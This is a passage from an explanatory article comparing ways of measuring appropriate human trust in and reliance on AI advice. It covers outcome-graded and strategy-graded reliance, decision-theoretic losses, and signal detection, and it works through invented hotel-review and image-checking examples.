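On this measure, honesty explanations did best. Mehrotra and colleagues estimate that trust was 7.8 points higher with honesty explanations than with the baseline after the AI made a mistake, but only about 3 points higher after it gave a right answer. People who saw honesty explanations therefore kept more of their trust when the AI failed and had less to regain. Fairness explanations had no significant effect on the meter.

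The two results are compatible because the meter and the categories measure different things. The meter shows how much people trusted the AI, which was equally accurate for all four groups. A person can raise it from 60 to 68 without changing how they tick the box or what they choose. The fairness explanations mainly made people's choices match their ticks more often, which the meter can't measure.

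It is also unclear whether the steadier trust was more appropriate. The AI's accuracy never really changed, so a participant who cut her trust by 35 points after two mistakes was probably overreacting, and an explanation that made the drop smaller would have helped her. If the AI had started to fail more often, the same explanation might have kept her trust too high.

The evidence is stronger for the fairness result than for the honesty result. Fairness explanations clearly beat honesty explanations on appropriate trust. On the meter, honesty explanations beat the baseline, but their lead over fairness explanations after a mistake was 3.8 points, with a standard error of roughly 3 points. *Building Appropriate Trust in AI* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2023), an early report on the same experiment, gave results only from the meter. A designer relying on that report would probably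 have chosen honesty explanations, but the full paper gives a reason to choose fairness explanations.

### Better on this case or better in general

Mehrotra and colleagues decide separately for each dish whether the person or the AI is better, based on whose answer was closer to the correct one. They could instead have compared the person's and the AI's average accuracy over many dishes. This choice can greatly change a person's score.

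Take the hotel reviews again, where only the AI is right on 32 of 100, only the participant is right on 12, and the two agree on the other 56. Now suppose that one version of her always believes the AI is better and always selects it, while another version always believes in and selects herself. Their shares of appropriate trust are:

| | Who is better on average | Who is better on each review | Each review, leaving out ties |
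|---|---|---|---|
| Always the AI | 100% | 88% | 73% |
| Always herself | 0% | 68% | 27% |

If choices are judged by average performance, the person who always selects herself is never right to do so. The calorie experiment's rule counts her as right about two-thirds of the time, mostly because ties count in her favour. When neither side is better, the rule treats a choice that matches the person's belief about who is better as appropriate trust, and any other choice as an inconsistency with a good outcome, so no choice on a tie can count as over-trust or under-trust.

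In the calorie experiment, no two options were equally far from the correct answer, so a tie meant that the participant and the AI had picked the same one. Participants still had to choose whose answer to submit. If the shared answer was wrong, the participant lost 10 points either way, but the trial still counted as appropriate trust or as a good outcome. The published shares combine ties with other trials, while RAIR and RSR leave ties out.

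The definition requires *T* to be either above or below *B*, so it has no category for someone who thinks she and the AI are equally good. In the experiment, such a person would presumably have left the box unticked, because she didn't think the AI was better. If she then selected the AI, the researchers would have recorded her choice as inconsistent, although it wasn't. They would have done the same for anyone who skipped the box and selected the AI. These cases may account for some of the inconsistent trials, which made up 28% to 41% of the total, depending on the group. A scale with "about the same" in the middle would have avoided the problem.

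Another way to decide who is better is to estimate how likely the person and the AI each are to be right on a given case. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) did this and tested three ways of using the estimates to guide people. All three improved appropriate trust, mainly by reducing over-trust, and did not cause under-trust. Suppose a participant has a 70% chance of being right about a certain review and the AI has a 60% chance. By this standard she should choose her own answer, even if it turns out to be wrong. But both chances have to be estimated, and a poor estimate would make good choices count as bad.

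Mehrotra and colleagues treat appropriate trust as either true or false in a given situation, and leave gradual adjustment to the study of calibration. They describe actual trustworthiness as a god's-eye view, so they don't suggest that participants could have known it. This makes their per-case rule coherent, but it also lets luck affect the score. In their pilot study, an American participant often relied on the AI for a dish from Myanmar, which seems sensible for someone who doesn't know the cuisine. If the AI happened to be further off than he was on a dish, his reliance would still count as over-trust under the rule.

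### Counting how much people hand over

A related measure is whether people delegate the right number of cases, regardless of which ones, as in the image-checking task of Jensen and colleagues. In their systematic review, Mehrotra and colleagues call this ideal trusting behaviour. The right number is the one that gives the best speed and performance, and a person's trust is more appropriate the closer she comes to it. For this approach, they cite Herse, Vitale and colleagues (2021), *Using trust to determine user decision making and task outcome*. According to *Adapted trust game*, a commentary on that study, participants who failed lost time.

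The best number is often all or nothing. If the AI is better on every case, and handing over costs nothing, the person should hand over everything. A number in between makes sense when something limits her, such as time. Suppose she has 240 seconds to deal with 30 images, and needs 15 seconds to check one herself. She is right 95% of the time, and the AI is right 80% of the time and answers instantly. She can check at most 16 images, so

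best number to hand over = 30 − (240 ÷ 15) = 14

and she can expect 16 × 0.95 + 14 × 0.8 = 26.4 right answers.

This method doesn't require a judgment about every image, and it takes the person's effort into account. However, two choices equally far from the best number of images to hand over can lower her expected score by different amounts. If she hands over 18 images, she can expect 25.8 right answers. If she hands over only 10, she runs out of time with four images unchecked and can expect 23.2. Both choices are four away from the best number, 14, but the second loses her five times as many right answers as the first.

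The count also doesn't depend on which images she hands over. Suppose the AI is always right on the 15 daytime images and right 60% of the time on the 15 night-time ones, so it still averages 80%. She can expect 29.2 right answers out of 30 if she hands over 14 daytime images, but only 23.6 if she hands over 14 night-time ones. Her trust counts as perfectly appropriate in both cases. Judging trust by whether her agreement rate matches the AI's accuracy has the same flaw.

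The best number also depends on the person's speed and accuracy, so a single number for a whole group will be wrong for people who are unusually fast or slow. In later work, Herse, Vitale and Williams (2024) modelled trust as a hidden state that a system has to estimate and calibrate to get the best outcome from the task.

### Choices made for other reasons

People also decide who should do a task for reasons other than who is better at it. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019) surveyed people about 100 tasks and considered four factors in delegation: motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. Trust correlated most closely with how much people wanted to delegate, but they generally preferred to keep the leading role. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people whether automating a task might take away the value or fulfilment of doing it themselves. *Collaborating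 with AI Agents* (2025) argues that delegating to an AI is socially easier than delegating to a colleague, because there is no relationship to protect.

Mehrotra and colleagues added the inconsistency categories because they anticipated this problem. Their example is a driver who doesn't doubt that an automatic gearbox works well but changes gear by hand for pleasure. They also mention people who trust themselves more but delegate to avoid responsibility. Without the extra categories, a researcher would have to wrongly describe the driver as distrusting the gearbox.

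"Inconsistency" is still an odd name for the driver's choice, because his belief is correct and the choice serves a goal that the measure leaves out. If the automatic gearbox is better, his choice counts as inconsistency with a bad outcome, even though he got what he wanted.

Some participants in the calorie experiment also had understandable reasons for being inconsistent. One thought the AI was better at identifying a dish but remembered that it had been wrong about a similar one, and didn't want to lose points. Another ticked the box and then ignored the AI to see what would happen, planning to do it again if it worked. The first participant may have had one opinion about the AI in general and another about its answer on that dish.

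Mehrotra and colleagues reply that their definition is meant for exclusive choices between a person and an AI, not for every kind of appropriate trust. They acknowledge that they did not explore people's reasons further, and suggest that later studies examine delegation of responsibility. This limit on the claim is fair, but the problem also affects the trials they count as successes. A participant who believes the AI is better, but selects it only to save effort, counts as showing appropriate trust if the AI is in fact better, because the measure shows only that her belief and choice match, not that the belief led to the choice.

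Some evidence suggests that beliefs guide such choices. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people were more likely to delegate to the AI when they believed more strongly that it would be right. The link was weaker for questions about images, where people often delegated anyway. To test whether belief is the cause, an experimenter could truthfully tell a random half of the participants that the AI is poor at a certain cuisine. If they stop believing that it is better at those dishes but still select it as often as the other half do, something other than belief determines their choices.

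## Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

A measure that depends on the correct answer can penalise people for bad luck. Suppose an AI labels 90 of every 100 hotel reviews correctly, and nothing on the screen distinguishes its wrong labels from its right ones. A participant who would get 60 right by herself follows the AI every time. She accepts all 10 wrong labels, so her over-reliance by the stricter formula is 100%. But if her errors are independent of the AI's, using her own judgement instead would have avoided 6 of its mistakes and added 36 of her own.

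### Grading the outcome or the strategy

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, gave names to the two ways of judging her. Outcome-graded reliance follows the usual definition and depends on whether the advice was right. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when a person accepts advice from an AI that she can expect to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. The two grades conflict whenever the side with the better prospects turns out to be wrong:

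| The AI's prospects and result | Her response | Outcome-graded | Strategy-graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to do better, but wrong | Follows | Over-reliance | Appropriate |
| Expected to do better, but wrong | Rejects | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| Expected to do worse, but right | Follows | Appropriate | Over-reliance |
| Expected to do worse, but right | Rejects | Under-reliance | Appropriate |

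Fok and Weld have two main objections to grading reliance by its outcome. One is that nobody can tell whether reliance was appropriate until the outcome is known. They ask whether it was a mistake to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to fail. The other is that identical decisions can get opposite grades. Suppose two people with the same details apply for a bank loan, and the AI rates both as unlikely to default. If one repays and the other defaults, a loan officer who followed the advice both times gets one good grade and one bad one, although she had no way to tell the applicants apart.

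They also complain that outcome grades can miss large differences in performance. In their example, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them see exactly when. With its help, Avery can expect to be right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and Blake 55%, yet both rely on it almost perfectly. This objection is weaker than the others, because Avery and Blake do use the AI equally well, and a measure of reliance arguably should give them the same score.

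Fok and Weld ask what information the expectation should use when a strategy is graded. If it uses only past performance, the best policy is always to follow the person or the AI, whichever has the better record, so the two together can never beat the better one. If it also uses details of the case, the person may do better. Experienced photographers know that automatic exposure is usually accurate but often wrong in snow, so they override it there. Similarly, a person who learns that an AI rarely raises false alarms may accept its positive results and check only the negative ones. Fok and Weld think explanations seldom add much unless they let the person verify the answer, as a highlighted path through a maze does.

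The participant who followed the AI on all 100 reviews had a good strategy if she had no way to tell when it was wrong, but a poor one if most of its errors were on, say, reviews in Spanish, which she read better than the AI did. To grade her strategy, a researcher has to work out how well someone could have done with the information she had.

### The best anyone could have done

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned this into a calculation. They begin by writing the experiment down as a decision problem with five parts:

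- the state, which is whatever the payoff depends on: the truth about the review, the person's own answer and the AI's answer;
- the data-generating model, which gives the probability of each combination of review, truth and answers;
- the signal, which is what the decision-maker sees before choosing: the review and both answers;
- the action, which is to submit one of the two answers;
- the payoff, such as one point for each right answer submitted.

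They then imagine a rational decision-maker who knows all the probabilities and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. An explanation of the AI's answer wouldn't help her, because she already makes full use of the review and the AI's answer. It may still help a real participant, who doesn't make full use of them.

Suppose a participant and an AI disagree about 100 reviews, of which 60 are of chain hotels and 40 are of hotels in her home town. The AI is right about 48 of the chain hotels and 12 of the local ones. She is right about the rest, which is 12 chain hotels and 28 local ones. She submits the AI's answer for 42 chain hotels and 8 local ones, and her own answer for the others. If the AI is as accurate on the reviews she picked as on others of the same kind, the scores are:

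| Quantity | What the decision-maker does | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always follows the side that is better overall, here the AI | 60 |
| Participant's performance | Follows the AI on 42 chain hotels and 8 local ones | 62 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Follows the AI as often as the participant, but on the best cases: 50 chain hotels | 70 |
| Rational benchmark | Follows the AI on all 60 chain hotels and herself on all 40 local ones | 76 |

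Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which someone chooses the AI's answer, which is the switch rate under another name. The appropriate level is that of the rational decision-maker, here 60%. The participant's is 50%, so she under-relies. The gap between the rational benchmark and the baseline, 16 right answers, is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sides. They use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

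reliance loss = (76 − 70) ÷ 16 = 37.5%

discrimination loss = (70 − 62) ÷ 16 = 50%

The participant loses 37.5% of the possible gain by following the AI too rarely and 50% by following it on the wrong reviews. She gets the remaining 12.5%. Reviews on which she and the AI agree would add the same number to every row of the table, so they don't affect the losses.

Even the rational decision-maker gets 24 of the 100 reviews wrong. She follows wrong advice on 12 chain hotels and rejects right advice on 12 local ones. The usual counts would include these as over-reliance and under-reliance, but this framework doesn't count them against her, because she couldn't have known better.

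### Why the usual definition can mislead

In several studies, people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Guo and colleagues point out that most of the loss in these studies came from accepting wrong advice, which is over-reliance by the usual definition, even though the overall result makes people seem to rely on the AI too little.

Suppose an AI labels 100 reviews and gets 80 right. A participant follows 15 of its 20 wrong labels and rejects 10 of its 80 right ones, so she gets 75 reviews right. She would have got 80 right by following the AI every time. Yet her over-reliance is 15% of all reviews and her under-reliance is 10%, which suggests that she should follow the AI less.

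Guo and colleagues call this a contradiction, which is a little strong. She does make both kinds of mistake, and she would do best if she learned to tell them apart. But the two counts don't show whether she can learn this, and if she can't, correcting for the more frequent mistake would move her in the wrong direction.

The usual definition also treats all mistakes as equal. It hardly matters whose answer a person submits if she has a 49% chance of being right and the AI has 51%, but it matters a great deal if the chances are 5% and 95%. Measuring losses in expected payoff accounts for this, whereas comparing her reliance level with the ideal level would not.

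### Three experiments analysed again

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one of them, Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was far more accurate than people. In all five conditions that showed the AI's verdicts, participants would have done better by always following them. If a person's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of the two would be right on about 94% of reviews, so choosing perfectly between their answers would add only 7 percentage points to the AI's 87% accuracy. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was badly suited to finding people who do better with an AI than they or the AI would alone.

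The study by Bansal and colleagues was better suited to this, because they had chosen an AI about as accurate as people. Guo and colleagues analysed its questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but they achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Explanations of the AI's answers made no significant difference, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so persuading people to trust it less in general would have helped little.

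In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's prediction from the start. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought their overall reliance on the AI closer to the right level without helping them choose when to rely on it.

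These results depend on estimating the rational benchmark, which is hard when every case is different. If a review appears in the data with only one true label, a rational decision-maker who learns from those data will know that label for certain and choose the right answer whenever the person or the AI has it. Guo and colleagues recognise that this benchmark overstates what anyone could know and treat it as an upper bound, but they use it for their main results.

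In the hotel example, the upper bound would raise the benchmark from 76 to 100. The participant's reliance loss would fall to 25% and her discrimination loss would rise to 70%, even though her decisions were the same. The method therefore exaggerates how much people lose by failing to tell cases apart. It also brings back the standard that the framework was meant to replace, in which the ideal person accepts all right advice and rejects all wrong advice. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower bound. Discrimination loss was still the main problem in the LSAT experiment, which makes that finding much more credible.

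Later work has measured how much useful information people and the AI each contribute. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compares decisions with what a rational decision-maker could gain from all the available information. In one of its analyses, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the possible value and people's own decisions about 15%. Decisions that people made with the AI's help contained 30%, less than half the value in the AI's predictions. *ComplLLM* (2026) uses the same idea to train language models to point out information missing from existing decisions.

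### Signal detection

Signal detection theory offers another way to separate choosing the right cases from following too much or too little. It applies wherever people judge from imperfect evidence, such as whether a faint light flashed. Let *H* be the share of right advice that a person follows, and *F* the share of wrong advice that she follows. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

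The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The score *d*′, or d-prime, measures discrimination, and is 0 for someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often. The criterion, *c*, measures a person's general caution. It is negative for someone who tends to follow advice and positive for someone who tends to reject it. If the researcher counts only disagreements on a task with two possible answers, *H* is RAIR and *F* is 100% minus RSR.

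The conversion matters because subtracting *F* from *H* can make a change in caution look like a change in ability. Suppose a person with a *d*′ of 1 and no bias follows 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice, a difference of 38 points. If she becomes much readier to follow advice, with a *c* of −1, she follows 93% of right advice and 69% of wrong advice. The difference falls to 24 points, although her *d*′ is still 1. The conversion assumes that the strength of the evidence follows two normal curves with the same spread, one for right advice and one for wrong, which may not be true of a real task.

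Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using the theory to study people who check an AI's output. They define the signal as an error, so sensitivity is the ability to detect errors and response bias is the tendency to report them. Treating errors instead of correct outputs as the signal leaves *d*′ unchanged but reverses the sign of *c*, so readers have to know which definition a paper uses. Langer and colleagues also apply the theory to unfair outputs, for which researchers must first choose a standard of fairness. One question in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which builds on this approach, is whether checkers can detect the relevant cues at all.

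*Beyond AI advice* applied the theory to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. These averages give a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to take any.

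This reluctance to follow the AI lowered people's accuracy. They got about 17.5 of every 34 disagreements right, and would have got about 21 right by always following the AI. With the same *d*′ and the best possible criterion, they would have got about 21.5 right, only slightly more than by always following it.

The same analysis tested having a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, break the tie when the first person and the AI disagree. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right and 53% when it was wrong, which gives a *d*′ of 0.48 and a *c* of −0.31. On these rough figures, people who had seen the advice and people who hadn't were about equally good at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Those who hadn't seen it did better mainly because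 they agreed with the AI more often.

The meaning of *c* also depends on what the researcher chooses as the signal. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. The signal was the presence of the theme, not whether the AI was correct. Recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time made people more willing to say that the theme was present, but did not significantly change their accuracy or *d*′. An interface that helped people explore the evidence without giving a recommendation had no significant effect on *c*.

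Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, and they are right that measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed it. It is less clear whether the shift was harmful. People without AI had a very cautious criterion of 1.16, and the largest shift, 0.34, brought it only part of the way towards neutral. The shift would be worrying in forensic work, where accepting a false match may mean accusing an innocent person, but it might be welcome in a search for missing children.

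Many researchers still score reliance by whether the AI was right, though some now interpret the scores more carefully. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance, scored this way, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

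### When calibrated confidence is not enough

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that an AI can't always solve the problem by showing an accurate probability for each answer. They assume that a sensible person responds to confidence in a consistent direction, which they call a monotone policy. For example, if she would call a review fake when her confidence and the AI's confidence that it is fake are both fairly high, she would also do so if either were higher.

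An invented set of 200 reviews shows how it can fail. The AI gives each review a 40% or 60% chance of being fake, and before seeing this the participant has either a weak or a strong suspicion:

| | AI says 40% | AI says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak suspicion | 5 of 50 are fake | 40 of 50 are fake |
| Strong suspicion | 35 of 50 are fake | 20 of 50 are fake |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 100 reviews in the first column and 60 of the 100 in the second are fake. Her suspicions are informative too. Of the reviews she strongly suspects, 55% are fake, compared with 45% of the others. But to get the most answers right, she would have to call a strongly suspected review fake when the AI says 40% and genuine when it says 60%. This policy gets 150 reviews right, while the best monotone policy, calling a review fake if either she or the AI is suspicious, gets 140.

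The problem is that the AI's figures are accurate only on average across her two levels of suspicion. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that a good monotone policy always exists if the chance that a review is fake never falls by more than a small tolerance as her confidence and the AI's rise. They call this condition human-alignment. One way to achieve it is to first ask how suspicious she is, then calibrate the AI separately for each level. In the example, the AI would show her 10% or 80% when her suspicion was weak, and 70% or 40% when it was strong. She could call a review fake whenever the figure was above 50% and get all 150 right.

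The researchers looked for evidence in an existing dataset of 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks. People's confidence moved in the same direction as the AI's, as the theory assumes. People did better with the AI's help than without it on all four tasks, but with its help they beat the AI alone only at recognising cities from photographs, the task on which the AI's confidence was best aligned with theirs. Alignment was worst for predicting incomes, where people with the AI scored 79.9% and the AI alone 80.0% on a measure of how well they separated the two possible answers.

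With only four tasks, many other differences could explain this pattern. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that a proper test would compare aligned and unaligned confidence on the same task. Their theorem proves only that such failures are possible, not how often calibrated confidence misleads people in practice. But it does rule out the argument that accurate confidence scores give people everything they need and that any remaining mistakes are people's own fault.

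### Whose payoff, and whose knowledge

A rational decision-maker maximises a payoff, which the researcher usually sets at a point or a few cents for each right answer. Outside the laboratory, one kind of mistake is often far worse than the other. An AI that checks pills, the example in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, can do more harm by missing an error than by raising a false alarm.

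The choice of payoffs can change whether people's trust is judged appropriate. In the ten datasets analysed in *Beyond AI advice*, people seemed far too reluctant to take advice. But by signal detection theory, their average caution would have been about right if giving up a correct answer were roughly twice as bad as refusing a correction. Many professionals may well weigh the two mistakes this way, since they have to answer for a mistake they made by switching. Paying participants differently for the two mistakes would help, but volunteers may still not weigh them as professionals do. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* suggests that this difference may explain why the kind of error an AI made had no detectable effect on lay people doing a simulated medical task.

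Defenders of the approach can reply that every measure assumes some payoff. Final accuracy, for example, counts all mistakes as equally bad. When researchers have to state the payoff, readers can at least disagree with it and repeat the calculation with another.

The researcher must also supply a model of what participants could have known. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for the limited information people have when they decide. But the rational decision-maker of Guo and colleagues knows how often each side is right about every kind of case. A participant who sees 20 reviews and never learns the answers can't discover that, so she may show a large loss even if she uses everything she has been told perfectly.

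The loss is therefore better read as a measure of what a better design might achieve than as a fault in the participant. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) takes this approach and suggests designing explanations to draw attention to information that people have neglected. One limitation it lists is that its method measures what an ideal decision-maker could gain. Real people may gain much less because, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes, they can misinterpret an AI's advice or give it the wrong weight.

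A more serious worry is that a policy can be best on average and still do harm. Suppose an AI reads 94% of scans from a new machine correctly, but only 54% of scans from an old one. One scan in ten comes from the old machine, so the AI is right 90% of the time overall. A doctor who is right 70% of the time on both kinds can't tell which machine took a scan, so her best strategy is to follow the AI every time. On scans from the old machine, she then makes 16 more mistakes in every 100 than if she had ignored the AI.

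Under the strategy standard, the doctor is not at fault, which seems fair, but the hospital may still be. If the screen showed which machine took each scan, she could follow the AI on new scans and her own judgment on old ones, and her expected accuracy would rise from 90% to 91.6%. A researcher can find this gain by adding the machine to the signal and recalculating the benchmark. The gain looks trivial because a large benefit to a few patients is averaged over everyone. To see the harm to those few, the researcher has to count errors separately for each group or give errors on those patients more weight in the payoff. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge a similar limit to their theory, which assumes that people want the highest average utility, although they may also care about fairness.

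A person who never checks anything can also meet this standard. Fok and Weld describe someone who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. They say that relying on the AI is clearly appropriate when the person is unsure, even if the AI later proves wrong. But a person whose job is to catch the AI's errors won't catch any if she never checks. Langer and colleagues consider reliable error detection crucial to effective oversight.

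As in the maze experiments, whether her strategy is rational depends on how much effort checking takes and how serious a missed error would be. A participant who earns a cent for each right answer may be rational not to check, but a pharmacist who did the same might not be.

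## One set of decisions scored by every measure

In an invented two-stage experiment, a person judges whether each of 100 hotel reviews is genuine or fake. The person's first answer and the AI's answer are both right on 55 reviews. Only the AI is right on 25, only the person on 10, and neither on 10. The AI alone would therefore get 80 right, and the person alone 65.

The experimenter wants to compare two interfaces, X and Y, using two groups that both start from these figures. People never change an answer that the AI shares, so the interface can only make a difference in the 35 disagreements:

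| | Reviews | Switches with X | Switches with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right | 25 | 20 | 12 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 7 | 2 |

### The scores

In the next table, over-reliance is the share of all wrong advice that people followed, and under-reliance is the share of all right advice that they rejected. The discrimination score *d*′ uses only the disagreements.

| Measure | X | Y | Better score |
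|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 92% | 79% | Depends on the aim |
| Switch rate | 77% | 40% | Depends on the aim |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 75% | X |
| Over-reliance | 85% | 60% | Y |
| Under-reliance | 6% | 16% | X |
| RAIR | 0.80 | 0.48 | X |
| RSR | 0.30 | 0.80 | Y |
| *d*′ | 0.32 | 0.79 | Y |

A company that wants people to use its AI would choose X based on the top two rows. A researcher who thinks people should agree with an AI about as often as it is right would choose Y, because Y's 79% is one point below the AI's accuracy, while X's 92% is 12 points above it.

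Two differences explain the other rows. X's users correct 8 more of their own mistakes than Y's users do (20 against 12), but they also give up 5 more right answers (7 against 2). Final accuracy includes both differences, so X is ahead by 3 correct answers. X does better on RAIR and under-reliance, which depend only on the corrected mistakes, and Y does better on RSR and over-reliance, which depend only on the right answers given up.

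X's over-reliance also depends on the formula. It is 70% (7 out of 10) excluding the 10 mistakes that the person and the AI shared from the start, 17% as a share of all 100 reviews, and 20% by the formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis. Four papers could correctly report four different figures, from 17% to 85%.

A paper's conclusion also depends on which measures it reports. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance but only 8 measured under-reliance. Anyone who reported only over-reliance would recommend Y without noticing that its users reject more than twice as much correct advice.

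Both groups also fail the test of complementary performance in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). They score above the person's 65 but below the AI's 80.

Some measures can't be calculated from this experiment. Nobody asked the participants how often they thought the AI was right. X's users may believe the AI is right 95% of the time and Y's users 80%, or the reverse, and the log would be the same. Nobody chose in advance whether the person or the AI should judge a review, so there are also no selections to compare with beliefs. The experimenter would have had to collect both the beliefs and the selections during the experiment.

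### How much people follow and how well they choose

X's users get more reviews right, although they are worse at telling right advice from wrong. Comparing each group with people who switch just as often, but choose at random which disagreements to switch on, shows how this happens. If the 27 switches by X's users were spread at random over the 35 disagreements, about 19.3 would fall among the 25 in which the AI is right and 7.7 among the other 10. The 14 switches by Y's users would divide into 10 and 4.

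| Right answers in 100 | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Never switching | 65 | 65 |
| Switching at random, equally often | 76.6 | 71 |
| What people actually did | 78 | 75 |
| Always switching | 80 | 80 |

Following the AI more often gives X's users 11.6 more right answers and Y's users 6 more. Choosing when to follow it adds another 1.4 for X's users and 4 for Y's. X's users therefore gain more overall, 13 against 10, even though they choose less well when to follow the AI.

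The gain from choosing has a simple formula. If *m* is the number of disagreements in which only the AI is right and *n* the number in which only the person is, then

gain from choosing = (RAIR + RSR − 1) × 2*mn* ÷ (*m* + *n*)

The last part of the formula is 2 × 25 × 10 ÷ 35, or about 14.3. The part in brackets is 0.10 for X's users and 0.28 for Y's users. Multiplying each by 14.3 gives the values of 1.4 and 4.

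Both groups would still have done better by always following the AI. But under the usual assumptions of signal detection, someone with the *d*′ of Y's users who was much readier to switch could accept about 94% of the right advice in disagreements and 78% of the wrong advice, and would get about 80.7 reviews in 100 right, slightly more than the AI. Someone with the *d*′ of X's users would do best to accept practically all of the AI's advice. Y's users are therefore skilled enough to improve on the AI but too reluctant to follow it, though the possible gain of 0.7 reviews in 100 may not be worth paying a person for.

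The two losses defined by Guo and colleagues lead to a similar diagnosis. Their upper bound here is 90 right answers, 10 more than the AI gets alone. Switching 27 times, as X's users do, allows at most 88 right answers, and switching 14 times allows at most 79. The losses, as shares of the possible gain of 10, are:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance loss | (90 − 88) ÷ 10 = 20% | (90 − 79) ÷ 10 = 110% |
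| Discrimination loss | (88 − 78) ÷ 10 = 100% | (79 − 75) ÷ 10 = 40% |

The totals are over 100% because both groups do worse than the AI alone. Even allowing for the inflated upper bound, the two groups need different help. Y's users mostly need to follow the AI more, and X's users need to get better at spotting its mistakes.

Real interfaces often involve this trade-off. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared different roles for an AI in decision-making. When the AI acted as a devil's advocate, people followed less wrong advice but rejected more right advice. When it recommended an answer directly, the reverse happened. Only an AI in the role of analyser reduced both errors, and only when its performance was low. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on features of the case,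 but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The margins of error were wide (the fall in RSR could be anywhere from 1 to 25 percentage points), so the results don't show whether examples would help on a given set of cases.

### Changing who is usually right

Now exchange the 25 and the 10, so that only the AI is right on 10 reviews and only the person on 25. The AI alone gets 65 right and the person alone gets 80. Suppose people keep their habits. X's users still switch in 80% of disagreements when the AI is right and 70% when it is wrong, and Y's users in 48% and 20%. The expected numbers of right answers are

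X: 55 + 0.80 × 10 + 0.30 × 25 = 70.5

Y: 55 + 0.48 × 10 + 0.80 × 25 = 79.8

Y now leads by more than 9, although nobody has become better or worse at judging advice.

| | X before | X after | Y before | Y after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 70.5% | 75% | 79.8% |
| Over-reliance | 85% | 79% | 60% | 43% |
| Under-reliance | 6% | 3% | 16% | 8% |
| RAIR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

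RAIR and RSR stay the same because each is a rate within one kind of disagreement. The *d*′ scores don't change either, since they come from the same two rates. Accuracy weights the two rates by how often each kind of disagreement occurs, so it depends on which reviews the experimenter picked.

X's users get 7.5 fewer reviews right, even though over-reliance and under-reliance both fall, because the advice is now wrong on 35 of the 100 reviews instead of 20. They make mistakes far more often when the advice is wrong than when it is right, so the extra wrong advice causes more mistakes than the small drop in each rate prevents. Comparing these percentages between experiments is therefore risky when their AIs differ in accuracy.

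For any mix of reviews, X's users get more right than Y's when

0.32 × (reviews on which only the AI is right) > 0.50 × (reviews on which only the person is right)

X leads Y by 0.32 in RAIR and Y leads X by 0.50 in RSR, so X is better if the AI is right in more than about 61% of disagreements. A designer who knew both ratios could work out which was better for her own application, but two accuracy figures from somebody else's experiment wouldn't be enough.

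In practice, people's habits might change too. Someone who notices that the AI is often wrong will probably switch less. But participants often get no feedback during the main task, which gives them little chance to notice.

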